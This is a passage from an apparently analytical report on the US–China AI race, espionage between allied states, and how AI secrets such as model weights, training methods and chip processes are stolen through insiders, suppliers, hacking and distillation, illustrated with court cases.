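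The exemption gives American cloud companies in Malaysia an advantage over Malaysian ones, even if Washington intended only to work with companies it can supervise more easily. Malaysia's disclosure rule addressed the American worry about diversion, but Malaysia was still subject to the new licences. Both cases suggest that Washington trusts a partner's promises less than its own power to approve or refuse a shipment.

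### The case for racing

Dodge and Hochberg would tighten these controls much further. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software, cloud access and skilled people, press allies to do the same, and develop AI as fast as possible. They regard any treaty limiting AI as a trap.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would cheat on a treaty limiting AI. American courts would hold American companies to the treaty, they say, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They cite China's record on trade agreements, German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear treaties. They also argue that because China is behind, a common limit would hold back the United States and give China time to catch up.

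They also think nobody could verify such a treaty, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without changing anything an inspector could count. They say Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, so its factual claims deserve extra checking. The argument is a serious one against rules on how states use AI, but it has less force against a limit on large data centres, which are much easier to find than a phishing campaign.

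The German example also supports a different lesson from the one Dodge and Hochberg draw. By their own account, the other powers knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond. Better verification would not have helped, but a credible threat of punishment might have.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gave a narrower reason for doubting that China would accept limits. He said at a panel covered by VOA that competition this close complicates talks on cooperation. A country that expects to catch up has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it in second place. But he thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

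The Institute for Progress wants a longer American lead for another purpose, to gain time and leverage for managing the dangers of automated AI research. It recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and working with China on guidelines and ways to verify compliance. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, too, a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions and still stay ahead. But the leader has to use its lead to be cautious, and Trump has said he will not slow down. China also cannot know whether the United States wants a longer lead for safety or for domination.

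### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs as a supporter of racing might see them. If neither state races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. This is again a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that two of these payoffs are too high.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because AI could cause a catastrophe in several largely independent ways. Even an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted could help the owner seize power, or could frighten a rival into a preventive war. Laws and institutions take time to adapt to such dangers. Racing also hurts technical safety work. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces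 it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true, but better models cannot by themselves produce a political agreement between Washington and Beijing.

They then reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner of a race may not gain a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. A state with slightly worse AI may still be able to defend itself, and it could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If progress became explosively fast, the leader might also lose control of its own AI.

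With the new numbers, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 points whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. The argument for restraint works only if one state's choice also affects the other's.

Suppose B holds back with a probability of 80% if A does, but only 20% if A races. Holding back is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points to A, and racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If A's choice has no effect on B, holding back is never worth more than racing. These numbers are illustrative, but the two sides do disagree about how much one state's choice affects the other's. Dodge and Hochberg think China will pursue the same goals whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think American racing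 would help convince China that it has to race. They do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they find that certainty unrealistic.

They therefore worry that talk of a race could bring one about. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who concluded in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment showed that it was pursuing a race to AGI. He also argued that describing AI development as a race creates mistrust, which makes cooperation harder. Xiao and colleagues include a similar warning from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University. She writes that if governments treat every advance in AI as a gain for one side and a loss for the other, they will find it hardest to cooperate on safety when they most need to.

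### What spending and policy can settle

Policy documents are enough to show that the United States and China are competing over AI, because both governments say so in them. Whether they are also racing to AGI depends on their motives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a state as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before others. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own companies and tries to slow its competitors.

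The United States now does both, so its policy looks more like racing than it did in 2025, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that no race to AGI was under way. But the sale of H200s to China does not fit this pattern, because a government that cared only about winning would have kept the presumption of refusal.

The evidence about China is weaker. Its published plans emphasise the use of AI, and its leading developers release many of their models openly, which makes a lead harder to protect. Their reported use of banned chips shows that they want to stay near the frontier, but they could want that for profit. A secret state programme would not appear in published plans.

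Spending figures also need careful interpretation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited low government investment in frontier AI as evidence against a race. Stargate's $500 billion is mostly a commercial commitment, and Dodge and Hochberg report that actual spending has lagged well behind the announcement. Private investment on that scale shows that companies expect AI to be profitable, but not that a government is directing them towards AGI.

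Policy dates can test part of the claim that the race is self-fulfilling. China set its target for domestic components seven years before the American chip controls of 2022, so those controls cannot have started its drive for self-sufficiency, though they may have sped it up. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November 2026 rule, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper. Their opposition shows that the controls cause friction, but not what China would have built without them.

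Budgets and plans cannot show whether China would cheat on a limit or match American restraint, because nobody has yet agreed on a limit or tried restraint. They are also poor evidence of how a government intends to use its compute. A data centre built to serve paying customers costs about as much as one built to train the next model, and the owner can switch between the two uses without telling anyone.

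## Why cooperating states spy on each other

Budgets and published plans don't fully reveal what a government's partners or rivals intend, and partners also withhold information when asked. In October 2013 James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that learning foreign leaders' intentions had been a basic aim of intelligence throughout his 50 years in the field. Asked whether allies spied on the United States, he answered "Absolutely", according to DW's *US defends spying policy* (2013).

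Few cases of spying between friendly states reach the courts. In *Spying on Friends and Foes*, Dictus (2022) examined a Pentagon list of 180 people who had some part in spying against the United States, mostly between 1975 and 2008. At least 73 cases involved spying for the Soviet Union or, later, Russia. Five involved spying for Israel, five for the Philippines, and one each for France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan and South Korea. Dictus thinks the list badly undercounts spying by friendly states, because when one ally catches another, both have a reason to keep quiet.

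### Intentions and negotiating positions

Clapper was testifying because news reports had alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, had monitored up to 35 world leaders, including the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. The reports drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The White House said that it was not monitoring Merkel and would not do so, but it did not deny having done so before. In 2015, German prosecutors dropped their investigation into the alleged tapping of her phone because they lacked evidence that would stand up in court.

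Clapper said it was crucial to know whether leaders' words matched what was going on. In 2015 WikiLeaks published what it presented as an NSA summary of a 2011 call in which Merkel was unsure what to do about Greece's debts. If the summary is genuine, it shows what an intercept can add to an ambassador's report, because a chancellor is unlikely to tell a foreign government that she is undecided about something that could unsettle the markets.

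*Why We Must Spy on Our Allies*, by the American defence analyst Elbridge Colby in The National Interest, argued that because an alliance commits Americans to fight for other countries, they have a reasonable interest in knowing what those countries are doing. Since the Second World War, Colby wrote, Germany had considered both acquiring nuclear weapons and reaching a separate understanding with Moscow, and Washington needed to know how it might behave. After the United States cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in June 2026, an ally could have used the same argument to justify spying on Washington.

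In a negotiation, a state wants to know what the other side will settle for. American codebreakers learned this about Japan at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. Israel feared the result of the 2026 talks between Iran and the United States, its ally, and allegedly eavesdropped on them. If it learned in advance what Steve Witkoff, the chief American negotiator, would concede, it could lobby Congress, leak the offer or take military action before anyone signed.

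The allegations come from two sets of American intelligence reports. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and other military agencies raised their rating of the Israeli espionage threat from "high" to "critical", above their rating for any other ally. They did so after American defence staff in Israel found software secretly installed on their phones to tap their communications. According to Business Standard, the agencies also listed older incidents, including one in 2021 in which Israeli military intelligence officers planted listening devices at the DIA's headquarters. The claim about Witkoff comes from other intelligence reports, which officials described anonymously to journalists. The DIA's report does not explicitly discuss the Iran talks.

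A White House official called the story false. The Israeli embassy said Israel's intelligence efforts were "aimed at its enemies, not its allies", in a statement carried by NDTV's *Israel Spying On Trump's Iran Negotiators?*. American sources quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US denies Pentagon leak on Israeli espionage, blames anti-Iran war sources* dismissed the leak as the work of opponents of the war. They may be right about the leakers' motives, but both governments would have issued the same denials if the reports were true, because they were still fighting on the same side.

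The two governments' aims had diverged. Al Bawaba's *US Monitored Israeli espionage targeting American and Iranian officials* (2026) cites a CNN report that the Trump administration had warned Iran through intermediaries that Israel might try to kill Iranian negotiators. The American officials whom Israel reportedly targeted for espionage included Colby, who was by then in charge of policy at the Pentagon.

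### Secrets that a partner withholds

Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, gave Israel classified satellite photographs and information about Soviet weapons and Soviet support for Arab states. American agents arrested him in 1985. He served 30 years of a life sentence and moved to Israel in 2020. According to Dictus, Pollard said that American intelligence agencies had endangered Israel by withholding crucial information. Israel also paid him, so his account of his own motives may not be fully reliable, but it does explain why Israel wanted the material.

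The United States already shared some intelligence with Israel but had ordinary reasons to withhold the rest. A satellite photograph shows how good the satellite is, and detailed information about an enemy's air defences can help a partner start a war that the supplier does not want. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, governments mark some documents as closed to foreigners and spy on allies because they trust each other only up to a point.

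Sharing secrets with a partner can give a state a reason to spy on that partner. A hostile service may steal a secret from the partner, and the state that shared it may have to spy on the partner to find the leak. The Heritage Foundation's *The case for spying on friends* counts this as a legitimate reason to spy.

### Commercial gain

Allies rarely threaten each other's territory, but their companies compete for the same customers. Pierre Marion, who ran France's foreign intelligence service in 1981 and 1982, later said publicly that he had set up a unit to collect secrets from American companies. He regarded France and the United States as allies in military matters and competitors in business. Press reports around 1990 named IBM and Texas Instruments among the targets. In 1993 the American manufacturer Hughes Aircraft stayed away from the Paris Air Show after a leaked French document listed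 it as a target. More than ten years later, the Los Angeles Times' *When Allies Steal Secrets* still listed France among the main friendly countries collecting secrets, along with Israel, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India.

The United States also spied in Paris. In 1995 France asked five Americans to leave, including the head of the CIA's station, and accused them of bribing officials for information on French telecommunications policy and France's position in world trade talks. American officials usually distinguish this kind of spying from stealing designs to benefit their own companies. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, argued in 2000 that the United States spied on European firms because they paid bribes to win contracts. The distinction favors the United States, because its companies often have the better technology and so have less to gain from stolen designs.

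Other cases involve private buyers. Ronald Hoffman, a manager at an American defence contractor, sold Japanese companies, including Nissan and Mitsubishi, software that identified rockets by their exhaust trails. He made $750,000 before his secretary noticed a suspicious fax. The sale alone does not show that the Japanese government directed the companies, though Dictus treats it as spying by an ally.

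To see what presidents wanted to know about allies, Dictus also analysed 48,099 entries on individual countries, from 1961 to 1973, in the President's Daily Brief, the secret summary that US intelligence agencies prepare for the president each morning. Entries on communist countries were more often about military matters, and those on NATO allies about economics and politics. By his estimates, entries on NATO allies also had about 5% more positive words and about 9% more negative words than those on communist countries, so the analysts were no less critical of allies. Because the briefs combine stolen secrets with what diplomats learned openly, they are better evidence of what interested American leaders than of how much the United States spied on allies.

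### Access through shared equipment

A state sometimes spies on its partners because it has the opportunity, before it has any particular question to answer. For example, a state that supplies its partners' communications equipment can listen to them cheaply.

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly bought the company in 1970. They had many of its machines built with weaknesses so that they could read customers' messages. The customers included Iran and several Latin American dictatorships, as well as NATO members such as Italy and Turkey. According to the CIA's own history of the operation, the Germans were uneasy about how readily the Americans spied on allies. The BND left the partnership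 in the 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018.

The buyers had chosen a Swiss supplier partly because Switzerland was neutral. They could test whether a machine worked, but few had the mathematicians to test whether it was secure against its designers. Governments whose ministries rely on foreign AI models will find it similarly hard to check whether those models are secure against their developers.

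States can also spy on their partners by tapping cables. In 2015 an internal investigation by Danish military intelligence concluded that the NSA had worked with the Danish service between 2012 and 2014 to eavesdrop on senior politicians in other European countries, including German Chancellor Angela Merkel. Under a separate arrangement with the NSA, Germany's BND tapped internet traffic in Frankfurt and shared data from it. Some of the search terms the NSA supplied turned out to target European governments and companies.

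### When spying on a partner pays

All of these cases involve the same calculation. Ian Bond of the Centre for European Reform put it into words for Dempsey (2014), in *Judy Asks Should America Spy on Its Allies*. A state has to weigh the expected benefits of stealing a friend's secrets against the risk of being caught and the damage that would follow. Adding the cost of the operation gives a simple rule. A state should spy if

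benefit > operating cost + chance of exposure × damage from exposure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the secret is worth 10 points, the operation costs 1, the chance of exposure is 0.2 and exposure would do 30 points of damage. The right-hand side is then 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7, so the state spies and expects to gain 3 points. With the other numbers unchanged, it would stop if the chance of exposure rose above 0.3 or the damage rose above 45.

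The benefit of spying on a partner is limited to information the partner would not have shared anyway. Bond notes that NATO and EU countries tell each other a great deal, so a country considering spying on a partner has to be certain that the partner is hiding something worth stealing. If diplomats could learn most of the secret by asking, the benefit in the example might fall from 10 to 4, and the operation would no longer be worthwhile.

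An alliance can change the damage in either direction, as these further invented cases show:

| Situation | Benefit | Operating cost | Chance of exposure | Damage | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 30 | 3 |
| Partner cannot afford a rift | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 7 |
| Spy has much to lose from a rift | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 60 | −3 |
| Partner would tell most of it anyway | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 30 | −3 |

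Being caught spying on a partner does little damage if the partner still needs the alliance. Germany relied on American forces for its defence and on American intelligence for warnings of terrorist plots, so it could not retaliate hard without hurting itself. In Hindustan Times' *How middle powers are rethinking espionage*, David Gioe, a former American intelligence officer, says that if intelligence cooperation broke down, "America would lose, but the Europeans would lose more".

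Being caught spying on a friend does a lot of damage if the spying state depends on things that only a friend provides, such as shared satellite pictures or sites for military bases. The friend can withdraw this help, while a rival that discovers a spy can expel a few diplomats but has no such help to withdraw. A friend's voters may also feel betrayed, and their government then has to respond even if it would prefer to forget the matter.

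By this reasoning, Israel should be more careful than most, because it relies on the United States for weapons and intelligence. But Bond points out that the Pollard affair did only limited harm to wider relations, so an Israeli planner in 2026 might reasonably have expected to get away with spying again. Some senior American officials were also easy targets for any intelligence service, because they discussed national security on personal phones and flew on private aircraft.

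The rule treats a state as one decision-maker, but the agency that obtains the secret and the ministry that has to apologise for the spying are different organisations. Cornelius Adebahr, another expert Dempsey consulted, noted that only a handful of people may know the benefit of such spying, while everyone can see the damage. The agency's political superiors may share its judgement. Clapper said that senior White House officials had known about the surveillance of friendly leaders, according to The Washington Times (2013).

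Agencies also find it hard to estimate the chance of exposure. They may expect a partner that finds a single microphone to complain in private, as allies usually do. But a leaker like Snowden can expose dozens of operations to newspapers on the same day. An agency that judges the risk of each operation separately will underestimate the damage from such a leak.

### Why promises not to spy are rare

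After the reports about her phone, Merkel said that spying among friends was unacceptable, and her government tried but failed to get a "no-spy" agreement with Washington. According to The Local, reports in 2014 claimed that the American intelligence agencies had offered such a deal and that the White House had then rejected it to avoid setting a precedent for other allies. Standing beside Merkel that May, Barack Obama denied that any offer had been made. He added that "we do not have a blanket no-spy agreement with any country" and said that the United States instead worked out particular rules with partners, including the British and the Canadians. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, included his answer in the report of its inquiry into the affair.

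The worry about precedent was reasonable. France, Italy and Japan would have asked for the same promise if Germany had received one, and each would have taken a refusal to mean that the United States intended to keep spying on it. Washington would also have given up more than Berlin under a mutual promise, because the NSA could collect far more in Germany than the BND could in the United States.

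Berlin would have had trouble checking that the United States kept its word. Nobody can inspect another country's intelligence service for operations it is hiding, so Germany would have had to rely on its own counter-intelligence to detect them. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that German counter-intelligence has a one in five chance of discovering an American operation within a year, and that Berlin initially thinks the United States is equally likely to be keeping its promise or breaking it. If a year passes without a discovery, the chance that the United States is cheating falls only from 50% to 44%, because an American operation would probably have gone undetected anyway.

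The two sides would have struggled to agree on what to ban. Some of the 11 September 2001 attackers had plotted in Hamburg, and no American president would promise to ignore a future cell there. Merkel herself called intelligence work indispensable against terrorism. She described the remaining dispute as a difference over how to balance surveillance against privacy (The White House, *Remarks by President Obama and German Chancellor Merkel in Joint Press Conference*).

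Germany got a weaker commitment. Obama stopped eavesdropping on the leaders of close allies, but he did so unilaterally and kept an exception for compelling national security reasons. The commitment did not cover the leaders' advisers, and any later president could reverse it. When a reporter asked Merkel whether trust had returned, she declined to say that it had, according to Lincoln Daily News.

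In August 2014 Der Spiegel reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had recorded calls by two US secretaries of state, Hillary Clinton and John Kerry, and had spied for years on Turkey, a NATO ally. German officials said the American calls had been picked up by accident. Hindustan Times reported that Germany may also have listened in on Obama. A mutual ban on spying might have required Germany to give up some of its own.

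The best-known exception is the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By mutual understanding, its members do not normally spy on each other. A 2013 article in The National Interest suggested that even a country willing to spy on its allies might decide that these partners were not worth the trouble. The decision rule explains why, since the five already share so much that there is less left to steal, and a member caught spying on the others could lose access to a worldwide collection system that it could not rebuild alone.

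Even this understanding has limits. According to a draft NSA directive from 2005, leaked by Snowden, Britain and the United States had a common understanding not to target each other's citizens, but each reserved the right to do so when its national interest required it. Under the draft, the NSA would in some cases not tell the British. Nobody outside the agencies can say how often any member has used this exception. Obama's answer in 2014 also suggests that the understanding was never a blanket guarantee.

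In 2013, leaked documents showed that Australia had tried in 2009 to monitor the phones of Indonesia's president and his wife. In 2014, the two governments signed an understanding that neither would use its intelligence services in ways that harmed the other's interests. Under that wording, either government can argue that a particular operation did no harm.

### What exposure has cost

Indonesia recalled its ambassador and suspended military and intelligence cooperation with Australia, including work against people-smuggling. Most of this cooperation resumed after the 2014 agreement. Brazil's president, whose communications the NSA had also reportedly intercepted, postponed a state visit to Washington in 2013. Soon afterwards, Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's for a $4.5 billion contract. A Brazilian official told Reuters that the spying had ruined Boeing's bid, but the Swedish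 jet was also cheaper.

In 2014, Germany reacted more strongly to discovering a suspected American agent inside the BND than it had to the reports about Merkel's phone, and told the head of the CIA's station in Berlin to leave. It had already decided to end a government contract with the American telecommunications company Verizon. But Obama and Merkel had agreed that May to continue cooperating on intelligence, partly because of Russia's attack on Ukraine. The French expulsions of 1995 might have caused even less trouble if the story had not leaked, because both governments had meant to settle the matter privately.

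The consequences for Israel were still unclear in 2026. Officials thought the Pentagon might restrict what it told Israeli officers, which would make joint military planning harder. Unlike an expulsion, such a restriction can last for years without anyone announcing it.

Some partners have recently begun sharing less with the United States, but mostly for reasons other than being spied on. The heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said in October 2025 that they sometimes no longer shared information with American agencies because they worried about political interference and human rights. Hindustan Times reports that other Europeans are also holding back information, and that at least one ally is preparing for the United States to end intelligence sharing. Donald Trump had briefly cut off intelligence to Ukraine in 2025, and his officials have privately threatened to expel Canada from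 the Five Eyes. The Cipher Brief's *US cannot lose intelligence partners* warns that the United States will miss important information if its partners can't rely on it.

Middle powers are building up their own intelligence services in response. In summer 2026 Japan created a council and a bureau to coordinate its intelligence, and it wants a foreign intelligence agency next. Sweden's new agency is due to start work in 2027, Canada is debating whether to create one, and the German government wants to give the BND wider powers. These countries are also worried about Russia and China, but *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated from the global* (Atlantic Council, 2026) describes a trend towards greater autonomy among American partners.

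A country can become more autonomous and still cooperate with its allies, because good intelligence of its own gives it something to trade. Sipher (2026), in *The spy game has changed. Who will master it?*, argues that Sweden and Japan can give their larger allies capabilities those allies need. Greater autonomy may also change both the benefits and the risks of spying on a partner. A partner that shares less has more secrets worth stealing. But if it also needs the alliance less, it can punish spying more severely, and a better intelligence service is more likely to detect it. It is too early to tell whether the benefits or the risks will grow more.

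### Does such spying steady an alliance or weaken it?

Spying on a partner could make an alliance more stable, because if each side learns that the other means what it says, neither has to prepare for betrayal. Roderick Parkes of the Polish Institute of International Affairs argued in 2014 that Germany was becoming a more active and therefore less predictable ally, so the United States was justified in finding out what Germany was thinking. He added that the United States had become unreliable too, which justified others in spying on it.

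But spying can reassure only the state that does it, and only if what it learns is good news. If listening to Merkel's calls had made the United States trust her more, it could hardly have told her so. If the NSA had learned that Germany was considering a separate deal with Russia, the alliance would have become less stable, at least in the short run, though the United States could still have used the warning to change Germany's mind before it made the deal.

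Stephen Szabo, then head of the Transatlantic Academy, a research institute in Washington, thought it highly unlikely that the information was worth the diplomatic damage. He said that nobody in Germany wanted to be seen as close to America any more. Adebahr cites polls in which nine out of ten Germans disapproved of American spying on their country's leaders or citizens. Gerald Hyman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whom Dictus quotes, also listed lost trust and a reluctance to cooperate among the harms, but admitted that he did not know what the United States had gained.

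That admission shows why the argument is hard to settle. When spying works, the information and any crisis it prevented stay secret, while failures reach the newspapers. The public record therefore makes spying on allies look worse than it may be. It can also make the damage look smaller than it is, because it leaves out the warnings that a resentful partner withheld. The public cases suggest that an alliance with a strong common purpose usually survives the exposure of spying. They are much less informative about what happens when partners already doubt that they want the same things, as the United States and Israel did in 2026.

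States that cooperate often plan for spying by their partners. In Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel, American and Israeli staff work together at a centre that oversees the Gaza ceasefire. One floor of the building is reserved for Americans and another for Israelis.

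## Which AI secrets are taken, and by what routes

Companies hold most AI secrets, whereas governments held most of the secrets that allies have stolen from each other. These companies hire staff from many countries, depend on outside suppliers and sell access to their models to strangers. Engineers sometimes take files to start a business or do better at their jobs, and a foreign government may benefit without having asked for anything.

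### What a thief gains, and for how long

The secrets differ in what else a thief needs to use them and in how quickly they go out of date. The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Secret | What the thief gains | What the thief still needs | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of one model | Chips to run it | Months, until better models are easy to get |
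| Training methods | More capable models from the thief's own compute | Compute, data and skilled staff | Until other developers find or publish the method |
| Chip designs and manufacturing processes | Fewer failed attempts at making chips | Factories, machines and materials | Often years |
| Plans and dealings with governments | Warning of what a company or ministry will do | Time to act on the warning | Days to months |

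Of these secrets, only the weights give the thief a finished product. But they don't show how the developer trained the model, so the thief may not know how to build a successor when the stolen model becomes outdated.

The value of a stolen manufacturing process depends heavily on who steals it. A country without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines can do little with the full recipe for TSMC's newest chips, while a company that already sells machines to TSMC could use a few pages of it immediately.

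Among AI secrets, plans and dealings most resemble those that allies already steal from each other. For example, a government negotiating with an AI company over a data centre would like to know what the company has offered neighbouring countries.

### When a page of notes is worth more than the weights

Suppose a state with 100,000 chips for training models steals a description of a method that gives the same results with half the compute. Its chips can now do the work of 200,000 for every model it trains, whereas stolen weights would have given it one model. In general, a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of k makes N chips as useful as k × N, so the theft is worth (k − 1) × N extra chips. The gains from methods that work independently multiply, so three that each halve the compute needed make the same chips eight times as useful.

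By this formula, a state with 1,000 chips gets the equivalent of only 1,000 more from the same page of notes. Methods are therefore worth most to a close competitor with a lot of compute, such as China, while a state that could never train a frontier model would rather have the weights.

A short description is also much harder to guard than a model, because an engineer can memorise a page and walk out with it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a company limits data leaving its network to one megabyte per second, copying the model takes over 11 days, and somebody may notice.

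Weights are worth more than a description of the method when the thief needs the model's abilities now, for example to find flaws in an enemy's software during a crisis. A description may also leave out what makes the method work, because engineers learn many of the right settings by trial and error and never write them down. If the thief's own researchers would have found the method three months later, stealing it saves only three months.

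The comparison could change as AI takes over more AI research. A stolen model that is good enough at research could help the thief find new methods, so its weights would no longer simply lose value over time.

### An engineer at Google

Insiders need no hacking skills, because their employers give them access. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. For about a year from May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They could have helped somebody build computers for training AI models, though they did not include a model itself.

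While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior post at a Chinese start-up and then founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that, when Ding copied the files, he knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese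 government. Ding did apply to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, months after the copying.

The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, saying that the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions do not require proof before a jury, so these do not replace the espionage verdict.

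### The recordings at OpenAI

A more recent case, which has not yet gone to trial, concerns plans and dealings more than technology. On 9 October 2026 US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. He is charged only with unlawfully recording conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

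Prosecutors allege that a Saudi engineer at OpenAI hid a recorder in a conference room used by the company's executives. In November they said they had found over 160 hours of recordings on his laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. They also accused him of photographing the confidential terms of a deal with another company, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

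Prosecutors also say that a member of the Saudi royal family urged Alfozan to come home and join a national AI project, according to a filing covered by CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. They say he was in touch with the Saudi communications ministry and looked for internal information about its meetings with OpenAI. They also say a Saudi military official rebooked flights for his wife and child after his arrest. ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段* reports that the defence identifies the official as the wife's brother-in-law. Either an agent or an ambitious engineer looking for a job at home might have contacts like these.

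Nobody has established that Saudi Arabia or any other government was involved. Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). One of his lawyers, William Pernik, told The National that the US government had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, and had shown the defence no evidence of either. His lawyers later described him as an over-curious tinkerer.

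A judge first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. In November he was granted bail of $1 million, and the judge cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* that he was free on bond by 25 November, with a trial expected in January.

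In the week the arrest became public, Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, went further. He said the incident showed "the lengths that people will go to" in trying to overtake the United States in AI or stay close to it, according to Frudd in The Epoch Times. The evidence made public since then does not establish that, and the bail decision does not settle the question because a bail hearing does not determine guilt.

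American prosecutors have in mind the case of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a jury convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics. That case makes the suspicion of Alfozan easier to understand, but it is not evidence against him.

### Suppliers, recruiters and investors

Chipmakers have to share a good deal of information with their equipment suppliers, because each machine must fit the process it will be used in. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, the Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment. Between 2023 and 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information, and they gave it to him. Kommersant's *Суд Тайваня вынес приговоры по делу о выдаче Tokyo Electron наработок TSMC* reports that it included material on the machines that etch patterns into TSMC's 2-nanometre chips. Prosecutors said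 the aim was to win more equipment orders from TSMC.

TSMC discovered the leak and reported it in July 2025. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison and three former TSMC employees to between two and six years. It fined the subsidiary 150 million Taiwan dollars, about US$5 million. This was the first ruling since Taiwan revised its security law in 2022 to protect core technologies, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft*. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court rejected appeals by two of the former TSMC employees in July 2026.

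The case does not show that Japan, a friendly state, spied on Taiwan. The judge found that Chen mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work. Associated Press' *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026) reports that investigators found TSMC material in the subsidiary's cloud storage, but that Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found that the company as an organisation was involved. Taiwan still punished Chen about ten times as heavily as the United States punished Ding.

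China may have used a similar route. In July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China. The case grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network linked to the Chinese military (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*).

Companies can also acquire knowledge by hiring people. An engineer who changes jobs must leave the files behind but will remember which experiments failed, and that can save the new employer months of work. Courts can punish the transfer of a specific secret much more easily than they can separate a secret from general experience, so much of the knowledge that moves this way never appears in a criminal case.

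Investment is another lawful route. An investor may see a company's plans before the public does, particularly if it gets a seat on the board. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI and agreed to build a data centre with it in Saudi Arabia. AFP reported the deal as background to the Alfozan case and did not suggest that Humain had taken any secrets. A minority investor may get no access to research.

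### Intrusion and distillation

The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives thought he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the public or the FBI. The hacker took information about methods, and the company's security around its model weights did not prevent the theft.

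In distillation, a developer asks another company's model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This requires no break-in and no access to the original's weights. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities, limited to those the questions bring out, usually at much lower cost than developing them from scratch.

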